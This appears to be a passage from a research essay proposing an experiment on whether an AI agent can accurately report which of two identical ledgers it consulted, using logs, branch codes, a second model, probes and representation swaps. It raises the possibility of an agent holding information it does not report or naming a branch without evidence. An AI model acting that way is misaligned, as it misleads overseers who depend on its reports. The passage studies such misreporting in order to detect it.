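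Many systems identify a file by a hash, a short code computed from its contents. A hash can show that nobody has altered the record since the agent read it, but identical records from the two branches have identical hashes. Distinguishing them requires an identifier in the log that depends on where each record is stored.

The bookkeeper still cannot tell from such a log whether the agent used the record, or what its words refer to after a redirection. For most practical purposes, she can set aside the dispute about reference, because she can see from the log which customer's record the agent had read when it marked the account.

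### A proposed experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how changing only the referent affects a model's reports about its reasoning. The following design is a proposal and has no results yet.

1. Researchers create two ledgers containing identical records for 200 accounts. The agent processes each account twice, once with its tool connected to the northern ledger and once with it connected to the southern one. The weights, the prompt and the random choices of tokens stay the same, and the software logs every connection.
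2. After each decision, the researchers ask what the agent consulted and which branch's ledger it was. The agent can answer "northern", "southern" or "I cannot tell", and it states its confidence.
3. In the first condition, the text contains no clue. The two answers for each account should be the same, and any difference would mean that something, such as a timestamp, had given the connection away. This condition also measures how often the agent names a branch without evidence.
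4. In later conditions, each record includes a branch code that is correct in 60%, 80% or 100% of runs, and the prompt states how often it is correct. If the agent relies on the code and nothing else distinguishes the ledgers, its best possible accuracy equals the reliability of the code.
5. In a final condition, the researchers redirect the tool between the decision and the question. In half of these runs the agent queries the tool again before it answers. The branch codes are correct, so the agent has enough information to say which record it used for the decision and which it read afterwards.

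To test for privileged access, the researchers should have a second model answer the same questions from the transcript. They could also train a probe to detect the branch code in the agent's hidden states. If the probe detects the code in runs where the agent reports that it cannot identify the branch, the agent has the information but does not report it. If replacing the internal representation of "northern" with that of "southern" changes the report while the tool is still connected to the northern ledger, the report depends on that representation.

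The condition without clues might give the most informative result. An agent that answers "I cannot tell" there, and names the right branch once the code is available, is reporting no more than its evidence supports. The bookkeeper could not tell when an agent was guessing if it confidently named a branch in both conditions.

The researchers should score the answers by the source of the record, which they can determine from the log, not by what the agent's words refer to. Otherwise they would have to choose between Burge's and Ludlow's accounts of memory before scoring the final condition.
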